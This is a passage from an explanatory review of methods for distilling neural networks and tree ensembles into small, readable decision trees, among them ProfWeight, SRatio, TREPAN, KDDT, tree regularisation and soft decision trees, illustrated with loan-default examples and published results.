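ProfWeight recovered 77% of the network's lead, compared with 8% for soft targets on the same data. This is one result from one company's data, and it does not show that weights are better than soft targets in general. Weights from the final layer did only slightly better than soft targets, which also come from the final layer, so most of the gain came from the hidden layers.

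ProfWeight needs a network, and it gives high weights even to rows that the plain tree already gets right. *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2019) introduced SRatio, which changes both features. SRatio weights each row by the teacher's confidence in the recorded outcome divided by the plain tree's. If this ratio exceeds a limit β, the row gets a weight of zero, because it is probably too hard for a small tree to learn. When the teacher is an ensemble of 100 trees, partial ensembles of 10, 20, 30 trees and so on replace the probes.

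Here are the ratios for the loan applicants, using only the network's final output and the one-question tree about debt:

| Applicant | Outcome | Network's confidence | Plain tree's confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | default | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 2 | default | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| 3 | default | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | repaid | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.20 |
| 5 and 6 | repaid | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
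| 7 and 8 | repaid | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Weighting applicants by the network's confidence alone gives more weight to applicants 1, 7 and 8, whom the plain tree already classifies correctly. CART still splits on debt, because that split has an average impurity of 0.220, against 0.274 for late payments. Applicants 5 and 6 now have less weight but are still labelled as repaying, whereas soft targets labelled them as likely to default.

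SRatio puts by far the most weight on applicant 4, the one the plain tree gets wrong. CART then splits on late payments instead of debt, because that split has a lower impurity (0.204 against 0.352). But if β is 3, applicant 4 gets a weight of zero, and debt separates the other seven perfectly. Having only eight rows exaggerates the effect of β. The 2019 experiments set β by cross-validation, and fewer than 1% of their training rows got a weight of zero.

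Those experiments used single trees on six public data sets, with a random forest and a boosted ensemble as teachers. SRatio lowered the tree's error in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Weighting by the teacher's confidence, without partial ensembles or the plain tree's confidence, lowered the error in seven comparisons and raised it in three. The factory result therefore looks exceptional, and it is more realistic to expect a gain of about one point from weighting.

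### Why probabilities can be better than outcomes

A leaf with only 15 past loans can give the wrong answer by chance, because each recorded outcome is partly luck. In statistical terms, the variance of the outcomes y has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p),

where p is each applicant's true probability. The first part is the pattern that the tree should learn and the second is noise. Soft targets from a perfect teacher would remove the noise entirely. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) traces the benefit of such targets to this formula, but points out that lower variance does not by itself explain higher accuracy. For a tree, the link is fairly direct, since less noise means fewer useless questions and fewer wrong answers in the leaves.

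A real teacher replaces the noise with errors of its own. Suppose that n training rows reach a leaf, that each has a true default probability p, and that the teacher's estimates are all wrong by the same amount b. The average of the hard labels has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, and the average of the soft targets has a squared error of b². The teacher therefore helps only if

b² < p(1 − p)/n.

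For p = 0.4 and 15 rows, the teacher's probability can be off by up to 0.13 and still help. The limit falls to 0.04 with 150 rows and 0.013 with 1,500. Soft targets lose their advantage when data are plentiful because noise averages out over more rows, while an error shared by all the rows does not.

The best teacher is therefore the one with the best probabilities, which may not be the most accurate one. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier theory. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) finds support for it in experiments where both teacher and student are networks, and recommends teachers that account for uncertainty in their own weights.

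Soft targets also give CART a finer scale for comparing questions. Li and colleagues point out that n rows from K classes can have at most (n + K − 1)! / ((K − 1)! n!) different combinations of class counts. With five rows and two classes, there are only six. Many questions therefore tie near the bottom of a tree, where few rows remain, and CART chooses among them more or less arbitrarily. Probabilities can break these ties, but whether this improves the tree depends on the teacher.

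With three or more classes, the network's probabilities can also show which classes are similar. If the network gives an image 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, the 0.1 indicates some resemblance to cats, which the label "dog" omits. A tree can use this information to keep dogs and cats together in its early splits and separate them further down. With two classes, the probabilities show only how likely each class is.

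In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) used networks as students to test whether a teacher helps merely by making targets less extreme, as some researchers think. One alternative they tried was label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the recorded class to all the others without using a teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, smoothing added about half a point of accuracy regardless of how many images the student had. A teacher added 25 points when the student had a tenth of the images and 2 points when it had all of them.

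The 25-point gain would mislead a bank, because the teacher in that experiment had learned from the full data set and its probabilities carried information from images the student never received. A bank usually trains both models on the same loans, as in the experiment with the smaller gain. On the largest data set in another of their tests, with 75,750 training images of food, the student was 81.8% accurate when it learned from the labels but 75.1% accurate when it learned from the teacher, whose own accuracy was only 70.8%.

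Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, also found that soft targets can do harm. On five small two-class tables, small networks trained on hard labels had an average AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for the full method with soft targets. The researchers conclude that hard labels are enough on clean data with few features. However, five data sets are few, and the researchers report a p-value of 0.004, although the test they name cannot give one below 0.03 with five comparisons.

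### When the teacher already knows the answer

Step 2 of the basic method runs the network on the same rows that trained it. A network that has overfitted those rows gives a probability near 1 to whatever outcome the data recorded, including outcomes that were bad luck or clerical errors. The soft targets are then almost the same as the hard labels, and the tree learns almost nothing new from them. This is a form of leakage, in which the information used to predict an answer already contains that answer.

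The problem is extreme in tabular foundation models, because they take the labelled training rows as part of their input every time they predict. On a five-class data set described by Tanna and colleagues, the teacher typically spreads its probability over two or three classes for new rows, but puts more than 99.9% on the recorded class for rows already in its input.

Leakage may also explain why soft targets often didn't change the tree's error in the 2019 SRatio paper. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained regression trees on soft targets in the same 12 comparisons, and in eight the error matched the plain tree's to two decimal places. Boosted ensembles and random forests often fit their training rows almost perfectly. Their probabilities would then be close to the hard labels, and CART would grow much the same tree from either. Liu and colleagues also took their logits from the network's own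 training rows, so their gains may understate what the method can do.

Raising the temperature does not solve this. It turns 0.999 into a milder number, but the number still depends on the recorded outcome. Out-of-fold labelling does solve it:

1. Divide the training rows into five parts, or folds, with the same mix of classes in each.
2. Train a teacher on four of the folds and record its probabilities for the fifth.
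3. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, so that each row's soft target comes from a teacher that never had that row's label.
4. Train the tree on all the rows with these targets.

The procedure requires training five teachers instead of one, each on a fifth less data. Li and colleagues repeat it five times with their ensemble teachers, for 25 in total, and average the results. The number of folds seems to matter little, since Tanna and colleagues tried three, five and ten folds on 20 data sets and found no detectable difference between the resulting students.

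Out-of-fold labelling removes false confidence, but it does not correct a teacher that has missed part of the pattern. To address this, *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) proposes a second remedy, which adjusts the student's training by the gap between the recorded outcome and the teacher's probability. With common distillation losses, the adjustment divides this gap by the probability. If the teacher gave a borrower a 1% chance of default and the borrower defaulted, the gap of 0.99 becomes an adjustment of 99. A few such borrowers could dominate a small tree's training, so the correction can add more noise than the soft targets removed.

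## Growing the tree on new examples that the network labels

Soft targets and weights make each training row more informative, but they do not add rows, and the lower questions in a tree are often chosen using very few rows. The network can label as many extra rows as are needed to choose those questions, but deciding what the rows should contain is difficult.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, uses the network's answers at every stage of growing the tree. It follows these steps:

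1. Replace the recorded outcome of every training row with the network's answer.
2. Pick the leaf where a new question could most improve the tree's fidelity.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training rows reach that leaf, make up the number with artificial rows that satisfy every condition on the path, and label them with the network.
4. Choose the best question for these rows and create two new leaves.
5. Label more artificial rows in each new leaf, and close the leaf if it is at least 95% certain that 95% of cases there get the same answer.
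6. Return to step 2 until every leaf is closed or the tree reaches its size limit.

Step 2 scores each leaf by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that end up there. A leaf with 10% of cases and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf with 40% of cases and a fidelity of 95%, which scores 0.02. This order makes better use of a fixed number of questions than finishing one branch before starting the next, as most tree algorithms do.

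A TREPAN question can combine several conditions. An m-of-n question is true if at least m of its n conditions are true, as in "at least two of high debt, late payments and no savings". An ordinary tree needs five questions to express that rule. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as they help separate the classes, sometimes also raising m by one. The tree then has fewer questions, but a reader may have to check several facts to answer one.

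Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, which is similar to CART, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n questions. Both learn from the original labels. The table gives each algorithm's accuracy on test cases, and the last column gives TREPAN's fidelity.

| Data set | Rows | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
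| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

TREPAN was more accurate than both, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. It recovered 73% of the network's lead over the better of the other two algorithms on heart disease, about half on votes and promoters, and 16% on protein-coding DNA. The gain was largest on the smallest data set and smallest on the largest. This pattern is consistent with the artificial rows mainly reducing estimation error, but four data sets are too few to establish that.

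On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's main benefit was smaller trees. They averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5 and 66 for ID2-of-3. A TREPAN question can contain several conditions, but even counting each condition separately, TREPAN's trees had 36 and C4.5's had 155. On promoters, TREPAN's trees had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's, so they were probably no easier to read.

### Born-again trees

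Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, also from 1996, learn from altered copies of real rows. According to Biehler and colleagues, a procedure called smearing slightly changes rows from the training set. It might, for example, turn a 42-year-old applicant with €3,000 of debt into one with €3,400. An ensemble of trees labels the altered rows, and the algorithm then grows and prunes a single tree on them alone.

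The method has trouble supplying enough rows for questions lower in the tree. According to Bastani and colleagues, it uses rejection sampling, generating complete rows and discarding those that do not satisfy the conditions on the path to a question. If only one row in 1,000 satisfies them, the algorithm has to generate about a million rows to keep 1,000.

### Sampling from a fitted distribution

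Bastani and colleagues' own algorithm generates only rows that satisfy the conditions. It first describes the training rows as a mixture of overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has a weight φⱼ, which is the share of rows it accounts for. Within the cluster, each feature i follows a bell curve with mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ, independently of the other features.

The conditions on a path restrict each feature i to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ. For that path, the algorithm gives cluster j a new weight proportional to

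φⱼ × Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is the chance that a row from cluster j satisfies all the conditions. The algorithm picks a cluster according to the new weights and draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ. The teacher labels the rows, and the algorithm chooses the question that most reduces Gini impurity. Like TREPAN, it always splits the most promising leaf next.

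Suppose half of a lender's applicants are about 25 years old and have worked for three years, and half are about 50 and have worked for 25 years. The standard deviation of age is five years in both groups. On a path for people over 40, 99.9% of the artificial rows come from the older group and so have long careers. TREPAN instead draws each feature separately, so about half of its artificial applicants over 40 would have the short career of a 25-year-old.

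Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of artificial rows grows, their tree converges to an "exact greedy" tree, the one a greedy algorithm would grow with unlimited rows from the fitted distribution. The proof assumes that no two questions tie for best. Even the exact greedy tree can miss a rule such as exclusive-or, because it is grown greedily.

In the main test, the teacher was the random forest for diabetes risk, trained on 404 patients with 384 features. At every size tested, the trees agreed with it more closely than CART trees and born-again trees did. With neural networks as teachers, the F1 score for agreement was 0.956 on breast cancer data, against 0.949 for CART. It was 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease data, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer data from only 97 patients.

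These figures measure fidelity, not accuracy, and the diabetes forest itself had an F1 of only 0.24 on patients' real outcomes.

### Rows that could not exist

Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants are under 25 and 20% have worked for more than 15 years. Drawing the two features independently gives 2% of artificial applicants both traits, a practically impossible combination. After the tree splits on whether the applicant is under 25, 20% of the artificial applicants on the "yes" branch have this combination. The problem gets worse further down the tree, where real applicants are scarcest and the algorithm relies most on artificial ones.

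The network's labels for such people are arbitrary, because nothing in its training data constrained them. If it labels them differently from other young applicants, the tree may use a question to separate them. The question does no direct harm, since no real applicant meets its conditions, but it takes up limited space in a small tree. A validator may also waste time trying to understand it.

In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) draw artificial rows evenly from each feature's full range. With many features, very few of these rows resemble real ones. If typical values cover half the range of each of 13 features, only one artificial row in 8,192 is typical on all 13.

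One of Lu and Lee's data sets has 506 records of Boston house prices, with 13 features. They extracted a tree from a support vector machine, another type of model that is hard to read, and two branches near the top contained no real records. According to one branch of a second tree, extracted from a random forest, a larger house in a poorer area could cost less than a smaller one in a richer area. Only 1.2% of the records fell on that branch. Lu and Lee advise readers to check how many real records support each part of a tree, and they ignore the empty branches.

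In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) create new examples at each node by taking the real rows that reached it, adding a little random noise to the numbers and occasionally changing a category. These examples stay closer to the real data, so impossible combinations of values are rarer. But if only ten real rows reached the node, thousands of artificial rows are variations on those ten, and the network's answers for them may not represent its answers for the next hundred real rows that arrive.

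### Real records without outcomes

Biehler and colleagues point out that an organisation may also have many real records with no recorded outcome. The network can label these records, which contain no impossible combinations of values. They cite an experiment in which one network taught another using training rows with the labels removed. That is a favourable test, because the unlabelled rows came from the same population as the labelled ones. In a bank, a record often lacks an outcome because the customer differs from those whose outcomes were recorded.

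Predicting losses on defaulted accounts, one of BPCE's tasks, shows the danger. A bank can observe such a loss only after a customer defaults, and most customers never do. A network trained on defaulted accounts will still predict a loss for a solvent customer, but there is no outcome to check the prediction against. If the customer has a higher income or more savings than anyone in the training data, the prediction is little more than a guess.

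Suppose the bank has 10,000 defaulted accounts and adds 990,000 solvent ones. CART counts every row equally, so 99% of the rows it uses to choose questions have no observed loss. The tree might then use most of its questions to reproduce the network's guesses about people who will never default, and become less accurate for those who do. The bank could reduce this risk by adding only solvent customers who closely resemble defaulted ones, or by giving the added rows a small total weight. Either way, it should test the tree only on real losses.

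Refused loan applicants also have no repayment record and differ from the people the lender accepted. But people like them will apply again, so the tree has to make predictions for them. Leaving them out of training would not make those predictions more reliable. The network's labels may help, but the lender cannot measure how much without accepting some of these applicants and waiting to see whether they repay.

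### A different first question

CART splits the eight loan applicants on debt first. If applicant 3 had repaid, debt and late payments would have tied, each with an average impurity of 0.25, and CART would have chosen one arbitrarily, then split on the other. Either tree would have predicted default only for people with both, so the two would give everyone the same answer. But a credit officer might conclude that debt matters most from one tree, and that late payments matter most from the other.

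In a larger tree, a different first question sends different rows down each branch, so every later question can change too. Artificial rows can settle some near-ties. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared the questions in matching positions. They found that 52% of the questions were the same with 2,000 artificial rows and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

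The number of rows needed depends on how close the competing trees are. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare candidate trees by their average error against the teacher. Let d be the observed difference between two trees' errors, and σ² the variance of that difference from row to row. To keep the chance that a fresh sample reverses the ranking below α, the number of rows n must satisfy

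n > 2z²σ²/d²,

where z is 1.645 for α = 5%. Suppose two trees give different answers on 9% of rows, and one disagrees with the teacher on 4% of all rows while the other disagrees on 5%. About 4,900 artificial rows are enough to tell them apart. If the gap is a tenth as large, it takes about 487,000.

Zhou and colleagues needed samples roughly that large in their 2018 experiments. They trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated rows with five features, then extracted a five-level tree from it 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the algorithm could use up to a million artificial rows per question. The extra rows did not noticeably improve accuracy, and the trees predicted about as well as CART trees grown on the original data.

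They also shortened an 88-question screening test for severe depression, using the answers of 836 people. With the extracted tree, each person answers at most five questions, and its result matches the forest's about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 artificial rows per question, only 86 of 100 repetitions gave the same tree.

How much this matters depends on the tree's purpose. When a tree is deployed, the path through it still explains each decision it makes, as Zhou and colleagues note, even if chance helped determine the questions. In a surrogate, a question that changes from one sample to the next reveals little about the teacher. An expert who wants to learn what causes default should be equally cautious with a deployed tree.

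### How KDDT stabilises the questions

Lu and Lee's knowledge distillation decision tree (KDDT) uses repeated sampling to choose the question at each node. It draws a large artificial sample, labels it with the teacher and finds the best question. It does this 100 times, keeps the feature that is chosen most often, and then uses that feature's most common threshold. Without this repetition, a small error in the first threshold changes which rows reach the next node, and the errors grow further down the tree.

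Lu and Lee prove that the chosen question converges to the best one as the sample grows. They assume that a single best question exists, that the artificial rows are spread evenly and that the algorithm searches greedily. For a feature that runs from a to b, they give an approximate 95% margin of error for the threshold:

± 3(b − a) / (2(n − 1)).

With debts from €0 to €10,000 and 1,501 artificial rows, the margin is €10. That is probably too small for most tables, because the derivation treats the teacher's output as a function of one feature, with the others averaged out. In an actual sample, the other features vary and add noise. Lu and Lee checked the margin on a function of one feature with a single step, where it held about 95% of the time for samples of 500 or more.

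In a simulation with two features, eight of the nine main questions used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97% of them. But KDDT is too slow to grow a whole tree, so Lu and Lee use it only for the few questions that people will read and grow large subtrees underneath with an ordinary algorithm.

On the Boston data, this hybrid had a mean squared error of 14.9, compared with 24.9 for an ordinary tree and 10.9 for the random forest it was trained from, so it closed 71% of the gap between them. This is not evidence that a small tree alone would do as well, because the hybrid's predictions also depend on large subtrees that nobody is expected to read.

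Stability also depends on keeping the same teacher. With the random forest as teacher, the three most important features in the Boston tree were the social status of the area, the size of the house and air pollution. With the support vector machine, crime replaced pollution. Lu and Lee consider both trees valid and suggest showing the first to a client who cares about the environment and the second to one who worries about safety. That seems a poor way to choose. The forest's lower error is a better reason to prefer its tree. Lu and Lee's other suggestion, to look for questions that appear in several trees, is more useful.

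Retraining the same type of teacher on new data can also change the tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from two forests, each trained on patients of a different healthcare provider. The two trees split on different diagnoses, partly because doctors had recorded them differently. The first provider used a particular code for high cholesterol for 2% of its patients, and the second used it for 19%. Impaired fasting glucose, a warning sign of diabetes, appeared in 1% of the first provider's records and 10% of the second's.

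More artificial rows cannot fix this kind of instability because, as Zhou, Xu and Hooker explain, uncertainty in the teacher falls only with more real data. An organisation can at least measure the problem by training several networks on random resamples of its records and extracting a tree from each. If the first question differs from tree to tree, experts should not draw strong conclusions from it.

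### Extracting a tree from the network's internal layers

TREPAN, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm and KDDT use only the teacher's answers. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks what an algorithm could gain by also examining a network's internal calculations. He defines distillation by adapting a standard definition of learning. A learning algorithm receives random cases and their correct labels. A distillation algorithm receives random cases and the complete source model f, including its weights. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a simpler model g such that

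P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

whatever the distribution of cases x. In the language of trees and networks, the student's fidelity must be at least 1 − ε. Distillation is never harder than learning f from examples, because the algorithm can always label the cases with f and then learn from them in the usual way.

Even if a network's predictions exactly match those of some small tree, finding that tree from the predictions alone is NP-hard. Boix-Adserà shows that the problem becomes easier if the network has a property called linear representation. For example, in a tree that splits on debt and then on late payments, one path corresponds to the condition "high debt and late payments". The network represents this condition linearly if some weighted sum of its units' outputs equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. The theorem requires this for every path from the top of the tree, including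 paths that stop before a leaf, and the weights must not be too large.

The algorithm first tests single conditions, such as "high debt", by fitting a weighted sum of the units' outputs to each. It keeps the conditions with a good fit, extends each with one more feature, and tests again. Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of conditions can pass, so the search stays manageable. The algorithm then combines the remaining conditions into the tree that agrees best with the network, by finding the best subtree of each size for each condition.

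Unlike CART, this search does not require each question to lower impurity, so it can find exclusive-or as long as the network represents the necessary conditions linearly.

Extracting a tree of depth r over d yes/no features from a trained network takes time that grows with 2ʳ and with fixed powers of d and the other quantities involved. Researchers conjecture that learning the tree from random examples takes time that grows roughly like dʳ. With 100 features and a depth of five, 2ʳ is 32 and dʳ is ten billion, although other factors also affect the running times. Extraction takes less time because most of the computation was done when the network was trained. An organisation that doesn't already have a trained network has to do that computation too.

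Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees of depths two to five over 100 yes/no features, with five trees at each depth. He trained a network to imitate each tree, using 100,000 examples, or a million for depth five. The algorithm recovered every tree up to depth four exactly when it kept the 200 most promising conditions at each level. At depth five it had to keep 1,000. It then recovered four of the five trees, and the fifth extracted tree was right on 97% of inputs. It tested about 540,000 of the roughly 2.5 billion possible conditions.

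Extraction may also need very few cases. Boix-Adserà shows that if a model of the simpler kind can match the network as closely as desired, the number of cases needed grows only like log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the allowed rate of disagreement and δ is the allowed chance of failure, however many candidate models there are. This is plausible because checking one candidate tree takes few cases. A tree that disagrees with the network on more than 5% of cases has less than a 5% chance of agreeing on all of 59 random ones. The network supplies the right answer for every input, so the cases are needed only to show which inputs are common. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues needing a million rows per question, because they wanted the same tree every time, while Boix-Adserà requires only an accurate one. His result does not limit computing time.

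The theory is less helpful when no small tree matches the network. Finding the best imperfect tree can then take many more examples, and for some types of model no finite number is enough. The extraction theorem does not cover this situation either, and the accompanying experiments used networks trained on labels from small trees. A network trained on Connect-4 or on real loans has probably learned something that no readable tree can reproduce exactly.

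## Changing the network, the tree or its inputs to ease the transfer

Soft targets, row weights and artificial examples all leave the network unchanged, even when no small tree can match it. Researchers have also tried to make the network and tree more alike by training the network so that a small tree can imitate it, giving the tree more powerful tests, or replacing raw inputs such as pixels with concepts that a person can name. A closer match does not always make the tree more accurate, and it can make the tree harder to read.

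### Penalising a network that needs a large tree

Networks with very different weights can be about equally accurate, so training might find one that a small tree can imitate. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, search for such a network with tree regularisation. Training chooses the weights W that minimise

Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Ω(W),

where the loss measures the network's errors and λ sets the strength of a penalty Ω. Standard penalties add up the absolute sizes of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2). In tree regularisation, Ω is the average path length of a tree that imitates the network. To compute it, Wu and colleagues run the network on the training rows, turn its probabilities into yes/no answers, grow and prune a tree on those answers, and count the questions that an average row goes through.

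This penalty has no gradient that can guide training. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how the total changes when that weight changes very slightly. Such a change usually leaves every yes/no answer as it was, so the tree and its path length stay the same and the gradient is zero. When an answer does flip, the tree can gain or lose a whole branch, and the path length jumps.

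Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, much smaller network that takes all of the main network's weights and estimates the path length. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient. The second network learns from pairs of weights and true path lengths. Each training step supplies only one pair, and the main network has thousands of weights, so the researchers add pairs from random weights and fresh training runs. They drop old pairs as the main network changes.

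They tested the method mainly on recurrent networks, which read a record one time step at a time. One data set covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 vital signs and laboratory results for each hour. At average path lengths of 2 to 10, tree-regularised networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with L1 or L2 penalties. Another data set covered 53,236 people with HIV. The AUC gain there was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15 for predicting a dangerous fall in one type of blood cell. Every method did poorly at short path lengths when predicting which patients would struggle to keep taking their medication.

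A sepsis specialist examined two of the trees and thought it made sense that the one for predicting ventilator use relied on measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital was stranger because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. These predictions led to ideas about what the data had left out.

The AUCs are for the networks, though, not the trees. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, so a hospital that used a tree alone could get quite different results. Wu and colleagues also count paths of up to 25 questions as short enough to follow by hand, but the experiments with readers tested paths of seven at most.

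One small tree may not be able to imitate a network for every kind of patient. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore fits a separate tree in each of several regions that experts define in advance. Doctors suggested dividing intensive-care patients by the severity of their organ failure or by type of unit. Training penalizes only the region whose tree has the longest average path, because a penalty on the sum over all regions could be lowered by giving everyone in one region the same answer. An intensive-care doctor who read nine of these trees liked the regions because they matched familiar categories of patient, and asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the trees.

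In the 2019 paper, the researchers also compared regional networks with ordinary trees trained directly on each region's labels, using four public tables, including Adult. As the penalty grew stronger, the networks' performance mostly converged with that of the ordinary trees. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to deploy the tree, because a network that has to behave like a small tree may end up only about as good as one, and a tree then gains little by learning from it. Wu and colleagues were not trying to replace the network, and they consider perfect fidelity undesirable because they want the network to do better than the tree on difficult cases.

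### A penalty without a second network

Schaaf and colleagues use a penalty that has an ordinary formula, called L1-orthogonal regularisation:

Ω = λ₁ Σ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁.

Each column of Wₗ holds the weights leading into one unit of layer l, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and I is the identity matrix. The first term pushes most weights towards zero. A first-layer unit with a single non-zero weight depends on one feature, as a question in an ordinary tree does. The second term pushes the weight vectors of different units towards right angles to each other, so that the units do not all use the same feature.

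Training with the new penalty was 30 to 70 times faster than with tree regularisation, which Schaaf and colleagues could get to work on only three of their eight data sets. The penalty raised the tree's fidelity from 81% to 92% on 100,000 hospital records and from 89% to 94% on the Titanic passenger data, and left it at 98% on the mushroom data. The method did badly on an artificial problem with a curved boundary and only two features, where a network has few single-feature tests to combine.

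The trees also varied with the network's random starting weights. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the hospital records with the same settings, and the trees extracted from them had paths averaging 16 questions. Each tree made the same prediction as its own network on about 98% of test cases, but all ten trees made the same prediction on only 59%.

Higher fidelity does not guarantee a better tree, because fidelity can also rise when the network gets worse. For example, a network that gives everyone the same answer has a path length of zero, and a tree can match it perfectly. Suppose a two-class network is 90% accurate and its tree has a fidelity of 88%. The tree's accuracy then lies between 78% and 98%. If a penalty lowers the network's accuracy to 85% and raises fidelity to 95%, the range becomes 80% to 90%, so the tree could end up more or less accurate than before. Schaaf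 and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, plot the network's AUC against path length, so their curves do not show whether the penalty improves the tree.

### Trees that send every case both ways

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree instead, and they did intend it to replace the network. In their soft decision tree, every question sends a case both left and right, with probabilities that add up to 1. Question i sends case x to the right with probability

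pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x·wᵢ is a weighted sum of all the features, bᵢ is a constant, and a larger β makes the choice more decisive. The probability of reaching leaf l, written Pₗ(x), is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf has fixed class probabilities Qₗ(k), which do not depend on the case. Training adjusts these and all the weights to minimise

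L(x) = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ T(k) log Qₗ(k),

where the target T mixes the recorded label with the teacher's soft target. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm around the sum, which would mean taking the logarithm of a negative number. The paper's description in words fits the version here.)

Suppose a tree with one question sends a loan applicant right with probability 0.7. The right leaf gives a default probability of 0.9, the left leaf gives 0.2, and the target is 0.8. The loss is 0.7 × 0.545 + 0.3 × 1.332 = 0.781. The right leaf fits the target better, so gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the weights to make going right more likely. Gradient descent adjusts all the questions together, whereas CART fixes each question before choosing the next.

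Training can get stuck if a question sends nearly every case the same way, because σ is then almost flat and the gradient nearly vanishes. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for uneven splits and halve its strength with each level down the tree, since questions near the leaves often should split cases unevenly.

| Data | Depth | Soft tree trained on labels | Distilled soft tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
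| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Measured against a soft tree trained on labels, the distilled soft tree recovered 49% of the teacher's lead on the digits and 17% on the letters. But switching to a soft tree improved accuracy far more than distillation did. On the digits, the soft tree trained on labels was about 14 points more accurate than the plain tree that Liu and colleagues grew to the same depth, and distillation added another 2.3 points.

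Soft trees use weighted sums, which reduce approximation error and probably explain much of this gain. An ordinary tree with 16 leaves can only approximate "income is greater than spending", but a soft tree can express it with one question that gives income a weight of 1 and spending a weight of −1.

The drawback is that each question may use every feature. A soft tree of depth eight has 255 questions, and on the digits each has 784 weights, or about 200,000 in all. With images, a person can view the weights as a picture. Frosst and Hinton show a question that separates 3s from 8s based on the strokes that would close the loops, and the first question on Connect-4 separates games played in the centre of the board from games played at the edges. A loan officer would instead have to interpret a weighted sum of age, debt, income and a dozen other features.

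Li and colleagues object that a soft tree is more like a tree-shaped neural network, and that its probabilistic paths make it much harder to interpret than a standard tree. Frosst and Hinton limit the problem by taking the answer from the most probable leaf. Averaging over all leaves is marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then include every question in the tree. Even the most probable path may have a low probability. If each of eight questions sends a case along that path with a probability of 0.9, the path has a probability of only 0.43. A large β would make the choices nearly certain, but each question would still depend on a weighted sum of the inputs.

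### A tree on top of a network

The neural-backed decision tree in *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) replaces only the last layer of a neural network that classifies images. That layer normally has one list of weights for each class. The method pairs the most similar lists, then pairs the resulting groups, until one tree contains all the classes. Each branch gets the average weights of the classes below it. The better an image's internal features match a branch's weights, the higher the probability of taking that branch. Further training then adjusts the network to make these choices correctly.

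This loses little or no accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the tree was 82.97% accurate and the original network 82.09%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the tree was 76.60% accurate and the network 77.23%. But the network still has to process every image, so the tree is not a student tree. Unlike a surrogate, it is the last step of the calculation, but the steps before it are still as hard to read as they were in the original network.

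The branch names are also uncertain. Wan and colleagues take them from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, so the branch above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". But the tree groups classes by the visual similarities the network has learned, so it may put birds closer to planes than to cats. WordNet has no suitable noun for a group such as "things found in water", which might contain both fish and boats.

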